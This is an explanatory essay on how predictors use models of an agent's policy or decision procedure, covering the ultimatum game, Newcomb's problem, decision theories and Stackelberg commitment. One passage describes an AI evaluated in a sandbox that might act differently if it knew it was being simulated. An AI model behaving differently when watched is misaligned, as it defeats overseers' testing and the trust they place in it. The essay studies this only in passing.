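# Predicting a decision procedure instead of a single choice: how predictors set terms and when the predicted agent can exploit them

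## What can be predicted: a choice, a policy or a decision procedure

In many dealings, one party (the predictor) forecasts how another (the agent) will respond, and acts on the forecast before the agent moves. For example, an employer settles on a salary after guessing what the applicant would accept. Game theory studies such dealings as moves between players, and decision theory asks what the agent should rationally do. What a predictor can do depends on how accurate the forecast is and on what it predicts: a single choice, the agent's responses to everything she might face (her policy), or the reasoning that generates those responses (her decision procedure).

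### A ten-dollar game

The ultimatum game is a simple illustration of the difference. Two people play it once, with $10 that an experimenter provides. The proposer offers part of the money to the responder. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing.

The Alignment Forum's article *ultimatum game* uses the game to model any sale in which no competing offers determine the price. Its example is a used car that could sell for anywhere from $5,001 to $7,999. Any price in that range benefits both sides, and the price determines how they split a gain of $3,000. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect a proposer offering $1 out of $10.

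A payoff is what a player ends up with, measured here in dollars and more generally in whatever the player cares about. Let t be the terms, meaning the sum the proposer offers. If the responder accepts, her payoff is t and his is 10 − t. A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. The best response in dollars to any offer above zero is to accept, because t is more than nothing. This reasoning leads to the forecast that a rational proposer offers $1 and a rational responder takes it, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* reports as the standard position in economics.

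People in laboratories don't behave as the textbook predicts. According to *ultimatum game*, responders almost always accept $5 and are more likely to refuse an offer the further it falls below that, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4. So a proposer who wants to know how low an offer he can get away with has to learn something about the particular responder.

### One answer, or all of them

Suppose he knows only that she will accept $3. He can safely offer $3, but he doesn't know whether she would accept $2, so he would have to guess if he wanted to keep $8.

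A model of her policy settles that. A policy is a complete rule that gives the agent's response to every situation she might face, including offers that nobody ever makes. As a function, r(t) takes terms t and returns a response. "She accepts 3 or more" is the function

r(t) = accept if t ≥ 3, and refuse if t < 3.

With whole-dollar offers from $1 to $9, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible policies. Learning that r(3) = accept leaves 256 of them, including "accept anything" and "accept only $3", while learning the full function leaves one. The full function also includes her responses to offers that are never made. If the proposer offers $3 and she accepts, nobody observes r(2), even though r(2) is the reason he did not offer $2.

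Predicting a single act is also not enough when the predictor tells the agent its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that she could resolve to do the opposite of whatever she hears, so her response to each possible announcement matters. The predictor therefore needs to know all of these responses, which again make up a policy.

Someone who knows an agent's whole policy also knows its next choice, unless the policy involves chance. Take a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* distinguishes two ways another player might simulate it. Simulating the robot's mixed strategy reveals only the probabilities, which don't help the other player win. Simulating its pure strategy reveals the move it is about to make, so the other player wins every round.

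A policy also differs from a commitment, which fixes one's future action or policy so that one will carry it out even when another action would then give a higher payoff. The responder who accepts $3 or more must refuse an offer of $2, and refusing costs her $2. If something binds her to refuse, such as a contract, a machine that answers for her, or perhaps a temper, she has a commitment. Otherwise, "$3 or more" may be only what she says she will do. Game theorists describe the simplest case of commitment as a game between a leader, who commits first, and a follower, who sees the commitment and plays a best response to it.

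### The reasoning behind the policy

Now suppose the responder reasons that she should accept any positive offer unless she believes someone is modelling her, in which case she should hold out for more. A proposer who watched her in games where she thought herself unobserved would write down r(t) = accept for every positive t, which is correct for those games. If she then finds out that he has this record, he can no longer use it to predict what she will do next. He can still predict her response if he has a model of her decision procedure, the reasoning or program that produces the policy, because he can work through it again with her new knowledge included.

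Something like this happens with real subjects. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher that included ultimatum games in which proposers could see what their responder had accepted or refused in earlier games with other people. Responders set higher acceptance thresholds in this treatment, building a record for future proposers to read. In the treatment without reputation, thresholds were lower but still above zero, which fits with some subjects being truly committed to refusing low offers and others only posing. While proposers can see past responses, a committed responder and a poseur may have the same r(t). Only a model of their reasoning can distinguish them, and the difference matters once proposers can no longer see those responses.

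A policy can shift for reasons other than the agent's knowledge that it is being modelled. *Ultimatum game* reports that a responder is far more likely to accept $2 if she knows that the rules forbid the proposer to offer more. The sum is the same with or without that rule, which changes only what else the proposer could have offered.

A large enough policy could also cover all of this. If its input includes the offer and everything the responder knows, including the cap on offers and the fact that he has her record, the supposed change of policy is just one more line in the table. The distinction between a policy and a procedure therefore mostly disappears for an agent whose possible situations someone can list in advance. It still matters because predictors rarely have such a list, and a procedure can produce an answer for a case that nobody thought to put in the table.

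### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem about prediction, requires a forecast of only a single choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, or left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all of this when she chooses.

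| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Papers differ on how reliable the predictor is. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume it is right 99% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no consensus on the figure and cites a treatment that uses 90%. The paper leaves aside perfect predictors because its author cannot see how one could exist in the real world.

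Four decision theories come up again and again in discussions of such cases.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Under CDT, she should therefore take both.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent chooses it. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both, so the agent takes one box.

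Under updateless decision theory (UDT), as Demski and Garrabrant summarize it, an agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed to do. She picks the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. She counts the effects of that output everywhere something runs or models the procedure, including in the predictor's head. She also takes one box.

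Philosophers still disagree about which recommendation is right, but a predictor can use each theory as a decision procedure, or at least the outline of one. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game has never seen the responder play but knows that she follows CDT. He can work out that r(1) = accept, because accepting causes her to be $1 richer. If she follows EDT, she also accepts, because once she has seen the $1 offer, refusing is only evidence that she will end up with less. If she follows UDT, he cannot assume that she will accept, because she may consider how her policy affects which offer he makes, and refuse.

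Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to what the agent will choose, however she arrives at that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with an imaginary predictor that rewards a procedure instead of a choice. It pays people who follow the rule "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes everyone else. A decision problem is Newcomb-like if its payoffs depend on a prediction of the decision, or of the policy or procedure behind it. The ultimatum game becomes Newcomb-like when the proposer bases his offer on a model of the responder.

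### What a prediction can rest on

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor can represent the agent with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so it doesn't have to run a copy of the agent to be accurate. They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators of different design that both compute 6288 + 1048. If both work correctly, both show 7336. If one sometimes makes errors, its display is weaker evidence of what the other shows, but it is still evidence.

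Past behaviour is the most familiar evidence. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), the agent isn't told how the predictor works. She trusts it because it has often predicted her choices correctly and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong. In the ultimatum game, a record of accepted and refused offers shows r(t) only for the offers people made, and the predictor has to fill in the rest. Even a partial record can change how a population plays. In the evolutionary model in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), fair play evolves if proposers can get some information about the deals a responder accepted before.

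A predictor who has never met the agent may still know how people in her group tend to behave. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* compares responders among Kenyan farmers and American students. When offered 20% of the pot, 10% of the farmers and 65% of the students accepted. At 30% the figures were 52% and 85%, and everyone in both groups accepted an even split. These percentages give each group's response function, the share of its members who accept each offer. A proposer from the same community might know this function roughly, but he does not know which sort of person he has drawn, so he has to work with probabilities. The agent may also doubt that the group's figures apply to her. *When to take one box, when to take two* notes that someone who faces a 90% accurate predictor might suspect that she has an unusual trait, shared by fewer than a tenth of people, that makes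 the predictor's success with everyone else irrelevant.

A predictor that knows the agent's rule exactly can prove what the agent will choose, without running the rule or observing anyone. In the *ultimatum game*, the proposer can first look for a proof that some offer earns him $10. He finds none, so he looks for a proof that some offer earns him $9, and finds one because a responder who follows CDT accepts $1.

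A predictor with an agent's source code can use it to prove facts about the agent's behavior or to simulate the agent. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage $100,000 for her. The company shares part of the code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it would cooperate or take the money. They assume that the AI either doesn't know it is being simulated or can't act on that knowledge. Without this assumption, the test would show only how the AI behaves in a sandbox, and Alice would need a model of its decision procedure to know whether her money was safe.

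### What counts as exploiting

One party exploits another when it gains more, at the other's expense, than it would in the same game, with the same players and payoffs, but without the modelling. Kovařík and colleagues make this comparison systematically, setting each game beside a version in which one player can also pay to simulate the other. Without that option, Alice expects the company to cheat and walks away, and both get nothing. With it, one equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own) leaves Alice $16,250 better off on average and the company $25,000 better off. Alice profits from modelling the AI but doesn't exploit anyone, because the company gains too. In other games they study, only the simulator gains, only the simulated player gains, or both lose.

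Whether a predictor exploits an agent can depend more on the baseline, meaning what he would have done without the prediction, than on his model of her. In the earlier example, the proposer learns that the responder accepts $3 or more, so he offers $3. If he would otherwise have offered $5 to be safe, his knowledge moves $2 from her to him, and he has exploited her. If he would otherwise have followed the textbook and offered $1, she would have refused and both would have received nothing, so the same knowledge earns her $3 and him $7.

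## How a predictor sets terms from an agent's full set of responses

Once a predictor has an agent's policy r, choosing the terms is an ordinary maximisation problem. He goes through the terms he could set, looks up her response r(t) to each, and works out the payoff u(t, r(t)) that he would get. Then he sets

t* = the t for which u(t, r(t)) is highest.

He doesn't need to persuade or deceive her. She responds as she always would, and he chooses what she responds to.

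### The best offer in the ten-dollar game

Suppose one responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive offer, so her threshold is $1, and another accepts only offers of $4 or more. The table shows how much the proposer keeps with each.

| Offer | Keeps if her threshold is $1 | Keeps if her threshold is $4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $9 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | $0 |
| $3 | $7 | $0 |
| $4 | $6 | $6 |
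| $5 | $5 | $5 |

Offers above $5 leave him with less. He therefore offers $1 to the first responder and $4 to the second. The calculation works for any policy, including odd ones such as "accept only $3", and always selects the lowest sum the responder accepts. Taken literally, this means a responder who refuses everything below $9 gets $9, which a later section examines.

### What a forecast of the individual is worth

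Suppose half of all responders have a threshold of $1 and half have a threshold of $4, and the proposer knows this but cannot tell which kind he is facing. If he offers $1, half of them accept and he keeps $4.50 on average. Offers of $2 and $3 do worse because he gives up more money and no more responders accept. If he offers $4, everyone accepts and he keeps $6, so he offers $4.

A proposer who can tell them apart offers $1 to the low-threshold responders and $4 to the high-threshold ones. He keeps (9 + 6)/2 = $7.50 on average, which is $1.50 more than if he offered everyone $4. The high-threshold responders get $4 either way, so his gain comes entirely from the low-threshold responders, who each get $1 instead of $4. When he couldn't identify them, they benefited from the other group's willingness to refuse low offers.

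The ability to forecast exploits people in the first population, but it hurts nobody when more than two thirds of responders have the low threshold. In that case, a proposer who cannot tell responders apart does better to offer everyone $1. With 80% low-threshold responders, he keeps 0.8 × 9 = $7.20 on average, and the other 20% refuse and get nothing. A proposer who can tell them apart keeps $8.40 on average. The extra $1.20 comes from deals with the high-threshold responders, who also gain because they now get $4.

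An imperfect forecast can still help the proposer. Suppose responders are again split evenly between the two kinds, and he identifies each one's kind correctly 90% of the time. When he thinks a responder has the low threshold, he offers $1 and keeps 0.9 × $9 = $8.10 on average. When he thinks she has the high one, he offers $4 and keeps $6. His overall average is $7.05, compared with $6 without a forecast and $7.50 with a perfect one. If his accuracy were below two thirds, he would do better to ignore the forecast and always offer $4, because offering $1 to responders he thinks have the low threshold would earn him less than $6 on average.

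### Why an offer-by-offer agent has no leverage

An offer-by-offer agent picks the best response to the offer before her and ignores how her responses shape which offers the predictor makes. Write v(t, a) for her payoff when the terms are t and she responds with a. For each t separately, she sets

r(t) = the a for which v(t, a) is highest.

In this calculation t is a given number. But she ends up with v(t*, r(t*)), where t* depends on the whole of r. Her reasoning has no variable for that dependence, so she can't use it.

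In the ten-dollar game, this agent accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers her $1. To get $4, she would have to be someone who refuses $1, $2 and $3. If she refused only $1, he would offer $2. But when she is offered $1, she compares it only with getting nothing. She doesn't consider r(2) and r(3), her responses to offers he will never make her. She also decides r(1) only after he has used his prediction of it to set the offer.

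The responder with a threshold of $4, by contrast, gets $4 because she would refuse the three lower offers. An accurate predictor never makes those offers, so her willingness to refuse them costs her nothing. The 90% accurate proposer misjudges her one time in ten and offers $1, which she refuses, and she gets nothing that time. She still averages $3.60, while a low-threshold responder averages $1.30.

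Getting better at the same kind of reasoning doesn't help the offer-by-offer agent. If she calculates v(t, a) more precisely, she accepts $1 more reliably, and the predictor can offer it with more confidence. Knowing that he is modelling her doesn't help either, as long as she treats that knowledge as a fact about the past that explains the low offer.

A responder who never considers the proposer's model of her can still get good terms by luck. Suppose she dislikes a lopsided split so much that she would rather have nothing than $3. Refusing $3 is then her best response given her preferences, and the proposer has to offer her $4. But she cannot raise her threshold in order to get a better offer.

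### Counterfactual Blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case with larger stakes, in which the terms are a threat. An artificial agent has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher known for honesty and for predicting AI systems well obtains the agent's source code and can then predict it perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

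Once the virus is deployed, an agent that follows CDT pays, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million or more by refusing. The researcher can read this in the agent's code and so deploys the virus. An agent whose code leads it to refuse would lose more if the virus were deployed, but the researcher can read that it would refuse and so doesn't deploy it.

| The agent's policy | Researcher's payoff from deploying | What the researcher does | The agent's loss |
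| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | +$100 million | Deploys the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse | −$150 million | Leaves the agent alone | $0 |

The calculation is the same as in the ultimatum game, but with only two possible terms, threatening or not threatening. The agent that pays is an offer-by-offer agent. It loses $100 million because it gives the best response to the threat, which is to pay, and the researcher threatens only agents that would pay.

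The outcome in this example depends on how cautious the researcher is. If the researcher thinks the agent will pay with probability p, deploying earns 100p − 150(1 − p) million dollars on average, which is positive when p is above 60%. A risk-neutral researcher would therefore threaten above that threshold, and a very risk-averse one would need much more confidence, but neither would threaten an agent known to refuse.

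Without that condition, refusing can be the worse policy. Let a be the probability that the blackmailer threatens an agent that would pay, and b the probability that the blackmailer threatens one that would refuse. Payers lose $100a million on average and refusers lose $150b million, so refusing is better only if b is less than two thirds of a. A blackmailer who reads the code correctly and cares about the money has a = 1 and b = 0. One who enjoys the damage, or who releases the virus by accident, may have a = b, and then paying is cheaper. Paying is also cheaper if the blackmailer can't inspect individuals and knows only that, say, 80% of such agents pay. Threatening everyone is then profitable, and the 20% who refuse lose $150 million each because the blackmailer can't distinguish them from payers.

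A policy of refusal deters only someone who predicts it and would lose by ignoring the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein meet both conditions by stipulating a perfect predictor who hates risk. Real blackmailers meet them to varying degrees. At these stakes, the two-thirds ratio shows how far they can fall short before refusing stops being worthwhile.

The case also shows two ways of choosing. One, which Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection, is to choose a whole policy first, as UDT does, and then look up what it prescribes for the current observation. The other is to take the observation as given and look for the best action. They argue that an agent using policy selection can always imitate the other kind, since "do whatever is best given what you see" is one of the policies it can choose, while the reverse isn't true. Before the researcher steals the code, CDT recommends building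 an agent that refuses, and would even recommend paying for a chance to commit to refusal. Once the virus has been deployed, CDT recommends paying the researcher. The next section covers the dispute over whether refusing is rational at that point. Soares and Fallenstein's harder variant, Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher has the code before the agent gets a chance to change itself, is covered later with commitment races.

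### Committing to a rule instead of an offer

The researcher's threat is credible because the virus carries it out without any further decision. In general, a predictor who can bind himself can do more than make single offers. He can commit to an action, or to a probability of taking each of several actions, and let the agent respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the predictor as leader and the agent as follower.

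*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage with a small game. The version here adds $1 to each of the leader's payoffs, which doesn't affect either player's incentives. The leader picks the row, the follower picks the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, because Up gives him one more than Down whichever column she picks. She can work this out, so she plays Left. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives him 2 and her 1.

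Now suppose he can commit to Down and show her that he has. Her best response is Right, which gives her 1 instead of 0, and he gets 3. Just announcing Down wouldn't work, because if she believed him and played Right, he would switch to Up and get 4. She knows this, so she would play Left anyway.

He can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If he plays Up with probability p, Left gives her p on average and Right gives her 1 − p, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. While she plays Right, he gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. He therefore chooses the largest p for which Right is still a best response, which is p = 1/2, and gets 3.5.

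If he plays Up exactly half the time, she is indifferent, and he gets 3.5 only if she breaks the tie in his favour. Otherwise he gets 1.5. He can avoid that risk by playing Up 49% of the time, which makes Right strictly better for her and still gives him 3.49.

He earns more by committing to an even mixture of Up and Down than by flipping a coin and then committing to the result. If he commits to the result, she sees whether it is Up or Down before she moves, and he averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. With the mixture, she has to respond to the probabilities without knowing the outcome.

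By the definition used so far, the leader exploits nobody by committing to Down, since he gains 1 and the follower still gets 1. Under the even mixture she gets only 0.5, so part of his further gain comes at her expense. She accepts this because she is an offer-by-offer agent. A Stackelberg follower always best-responds, so the leader can work out her entire policy from her payoffs.

The leader's best commitment can change if she has a different policy. Suppose that she plays Right only if he commits fully to Down, and plays Left otherwise. Any mixture that includes Up now earns him 1 + p, which is at most 2, while committing to Down earns him 3. He therefore commits to Down, and she gets 1 instead of 0.5. This policy requires her to be willing to play Left even when Right would give her more. If he played Up with a 25% chance, for example, Left would give her 0.25 and Right would give her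 0.75. Like a responder with a $4 threshold who is willing to refuse lower offers, she doesn't have to make this sacrifice if he predicts it.

Commitment can also hurt the leader. In rock, paper, scissors, anyone who commits to rock and lets the opponent know will lose. Conitzer explains why the best *mixed* commitment never leaves the leader worse off than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in his favor. The leader can always commit to his part of such an equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is then still a best response, so her tie-breaking ensures that he does at least as well as before. In rock, paper, scissors, the optimal commitment is to play each move a third of the time, which neither helps nor hurts him. The optimal mixed commitment also leaves the leader's expected payoff at its equilibrium level in every other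 two-player zero-sum game.

Security forces use this idea, and Conitzer cites work on airport security in Los Angeles and on US Coast Guard patrols. A force that randomises its patrols has committed to a mixed strategy. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often each target has guards, but not where the guards will be tomorrow. The attacker then picks the target that looks best given those frequencies, and the defender chooses the frequencies with that response in mind.

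### Finding the best commitment

When each side has two actions, the leader can find his best mixture by hand. With more actions he needs an algorithm, and trying every possible mixture quickly becomes impractical. With ten actions and probabilities in steps of one percent, there are about 4 trillion mixtures.

Conitzer and Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. It goes through the follower's actions one at a time. For each action j, it finds the mixture that pays the leader most among those to which j is a best response. Let p(i) be the probability that he plays his action i, and let u(i, j) and v(i, j) be the leader's and the follower's payoffs when he plays i and she plays j. The problem for action j is then

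maximise Σ p(i) · u(i, j)

subject to Σ p(i) · [v(i, j) − v(i, k)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action k,

with every p(i) ≥ 0 and Σ p(i) = 1.

The sums run over the leader's actions. The first line is his expected payoff if she plays j, and the second ensures that no other action would give her more. Since every expression is linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The method skips any j that no mixture makes a best response. Among the remaining programs, the leader picks the one with the highest value and commits to its mixture.

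He solves two programs. For Left, he maximises 2p + (1 − p) subject to p ≥ 1 − p, which gives a payoff of 2 at p = 1. For Right, he maximises 4p + 3(1 − p) subject to 1 − p ≥ p, which gives a payoff of 3.5 at p = 1/2. Since 3.5 is higher, he commits to the even mixture.

The method divides the leader's possible mixtures into regions according to which follower action is her best response. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses the fact that some optimal commitment always lies at an extreme point, or corner, of one of these regions. In the example, the regions are the values of p from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1, so the corners are 0, 1/2 and 1. He picks 1/2, where she is just willing to play Right. Like offering exactly $4 to someone whose threshold is $4, this can fail if he is slightly wrong about her. If her payoff from Up and Left were 1.1 instead of 1, an even mixture would give her 0.55 from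 Left and 0.5 from Right, so she would play Left and he would get 1.5. A leader with an imperfect model should therefore stay some distance inside the region, and the less sure he is of her payoffs, the more of his own payoff he has to give up.

Conitzer and Korzhyk later combined the programs into one, in which the leader draws a pair of actions at random and tells the follower her half. He has to choose the probabilities so that following his advice is best for her. With one follower, he never needs to vary the advice, so the result is the same as before. But *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that the separate programs also give the leader's best mixture for each of the follower's other actions. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lets the leader also commit to payments that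 depend on the outcome.

All of this assumes that the leader knows which follower he is facing. If he knows only the probabilities of several types with different payoffs, like the proposer who can't tell the two kinds of responder apart, finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard. Computer scientists know no fast general method for such problems and doubt that one exists. Forecasting the individual follower therefore raises what the leader can get, as in the ten-dollar game, and also makes his best commitment easier to compute.

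### Measuring how people respond

Experimenters can measure a person's response function directly. The ordinary ultimatum game reveals r(t) for only one t. In the strategy method, devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, the responder says in advance how she would answer every offer. In a typical set-up, described in *How Cortisol Reactivity Influences Prosocial Decision-Making*, responders stated whether they would accept 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens out of 100. The experimenters then matched each responder with a proposer's real offer and paid both players according to the responder's answer to that offer.

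*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, some using the ordinary version and some the strategy method. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejections were rarer when more money was at stake.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that the strategy method raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. If that is right, a proposer who relied on what responders say in advance would overestimate how much he has to offer them face to face. But the evidence for the exact figure is thin. About 12 of the 75 results came from the strategy method, and nine of those lack a rejection rate because the researchers couldn't work one out, which would leave only about three for the comparison. The strategy-method studies in their data also asked only for a minimum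 acceptable offer, so they couldn't have detected an unusual policy such as accepting $3 but refusing $6.

Rejection rates differed between regions, but offers did not differ significantly. Asian responders rejected similar offers more often than American ones did. A proposer who optimised against his own region's response function would normally offer more where people reject more. Either proposers don't adjust this finely, or 75 averages are too few to detect the adjustment.

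More recent figures are similar. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarise several meta-analyses and report a mean offer of 41.5%, a mean acceptance threshold of 27.1% and a rejection rate of 16%. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. They report that nearly everyone rejects the lowest offers and almost no one rejects half, with the rejection rate falling roughly in a straight line between the two.

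With that line, a proposer can calculate his best offer to a stranger. If he offers a share s of up to one half, she accepts with probability 2s, so he keeps an average share of 2s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2. Out of $10, he averages $5.00 if he offers half, $4.80 if he offers 40%, and $4.20 if he offers 30%. So a proposer who cares only about money has good reason to offer close to half, and the usual offer of about 40% costs him only about $0.20 on average.

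Schank and Miller call the gap between average offers and average thresholds puzzling, because proposers could exploit it by offering less. They try to explain it with a model of human evolution. The spread of thresholds may well need such an explanation, but given that spread, a proposer who doesn't know whom he is facing can't exploit the gap. If he offered the average threshold of 27.1%, the straight line implies that only 54% of responders would accept, and he would average about $3.95.

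Data from a single experiment give much the same answer. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports acceptance rates at seven offer sizes for about 90 participants. The study was about paranoia, so its participants may not be typical, but its figures are detailed enough to do the full calculation. The last column is the acceptance rate multiplied by the amount the proposer would keep out of $10.

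| Share offered | Accepted | Proposer's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27% | $2.46 |
| 20% | 38% | $3.06 |
| 25% | 45% | $3.36 |
| 30% | 58% | $4.08 |
| 35% | 60% | $3.91 |
| 40% | 81% | $4.88 |
| 50% | 99% | $4.94 |

Again half is the best offer to a stranger, though 40% is almost as good. Now suppose that every participant has a fixed threshold at one of these seven levels and that the proposer knows it. He would offer 10% to the 27% of people who accept that, 20% to the next 11%, and so on. His average would rise from $4.94 to about $7.04, and the responders' average would fall by the same amount, to about $2.85. As in the example with two thresholds, his gain from predicting individuals, around $2 out of $10, would come entirely from people who would have accepted less than he'd otherwise have offered.

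Fixed thresholds are an idealisation, but participants came close to them for the lowest offers. For offers of 10%, the standard deviation of acceptance rates between participants was 0.43. If every participant had either always accepted or always refused, the standard deviation would have been about 0.45. Most people therefore seem to have been consistent at that level, and a proposer could have learned a lot from someone's earlier answers. For offers of 30%, the standard deviation was 0.35, compared with a possible 0.49, which suggests that more people varied their answers.

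People's answers also depend on what else the proposer could have offered, as with the cap on offers mentioned earlier, and a table of acceptance rates by offer size leaves this out. In the experiments in *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders rejected an 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered an even split instead, and significantly less often when his alternative was to keep everything. A proposer who measured r(2) in one of these games and used it in another would have misjudged his chances.

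It also matters whether refusing hurts the proposer. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses hers. Participants rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game. Most of those who refused in the ultimatum game took the money when refusing would have cost only themselves, so they were not simply too angry to accept it. In the impunity game, a proposer who can perfectly predict the responder's refusals still has no financial reason to offer more than the minimum, because his payoff is 10 − t whatever she does.

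## Newcomb-like problems as cases of one-sided modelling

Newcomb's predictor, unlike the proposer in the impunity game, bases his move entirely on what he expects the agent to do, so her policy largely determines what she finds in the opaque box.

### The agent acts last but leads

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stated goal. Suppose he only wants to be right, and gets 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The problem then becomes a small game. The agent's payoff is listed first.

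| | He fills the opaque box | He leaves it empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes one box | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

If they chose at the same time, she would take both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more in either column. He could work this out and would leave the box empty, so she would get $1,000. If she could commit to taking one box and show him that she had, his best response would be to fill it, and she would get $1,000,000. This would be a Stackelberg game with her as the leader and him as the follower.

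An accurate forecast puts the agent in the leader's position even though she acts last, because the predictor reads her policy in advance and responds to it. She doesn't have to announce anything, and she can't opt out. If her reasoning will lead her to take both boxes once the predictor has closed them, he reads that policy, whatever she intended beforehand.

A leader can sometimes gain by randomising, and she can here. If she decides by tossing a fair coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, filling the box is as good for him as leaving it empty. If he fills it, she averages $1,000,500. Most versions of the problem rule this out by assuming that he can foresee the result of any randomising she does.

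### What each theory holds fixed

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Agents who follow CDT, EDT and FDT can face the same payoffs and have the same beliefs about the predictor, but they differ in what they hold fixed when they imagine choosing differently.

Under CDT, she holds fixed everything that her act doesn't cause, including what is in the opaque box. If m is her probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000m and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. Since m is the same in both sums, taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the values of m and p.

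Under EDT, she holds fixed only what she has observed and lets everything else vary with her act according to the correlations she believes in. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. She should therefore take one box if the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected value of one box | Expected value of both |
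| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is this low because the transparent box holds so little compared with the opaque one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Under FDT, the agent lets the forecast and everything else that depends on her procedure's output change with that output, and holds the rest fixed. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT.

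FDT and EDT differ when a correlation doesn't come from anyone modelling the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old example in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same amounts as in Newcomb's problem. An agent following EDT doesn't smoke, because abstaining would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. An agent following CDT or FDT smokes, because her decision doesn't affect whether she has it.

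They concede that the example is unfair to EDT. An agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so abstaining tells her nothing more. But they use the example to show that even CDT treats a predictor differently from a lesion. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

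### When she can see into both boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the $1,000,000 is there before she chooses, so she can act in a way that no predictor, however good, can forecast correctly. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of an agent who takes one box only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box and puts the million in, she takes both, and if he forecasts that she will take both and leaves the million out, she takes one.

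The opposite policy, taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, makes either forecast come true, and the problem doesn't specify which one the predictor makes.

| If she sees $1,000,000 | If she sees an empty box | Forecasts of her act that would come true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | One box | Only "one box" |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Only "both boxes" |
| One box | Both boxes | Either |
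| Both boxes | One box | Neither |

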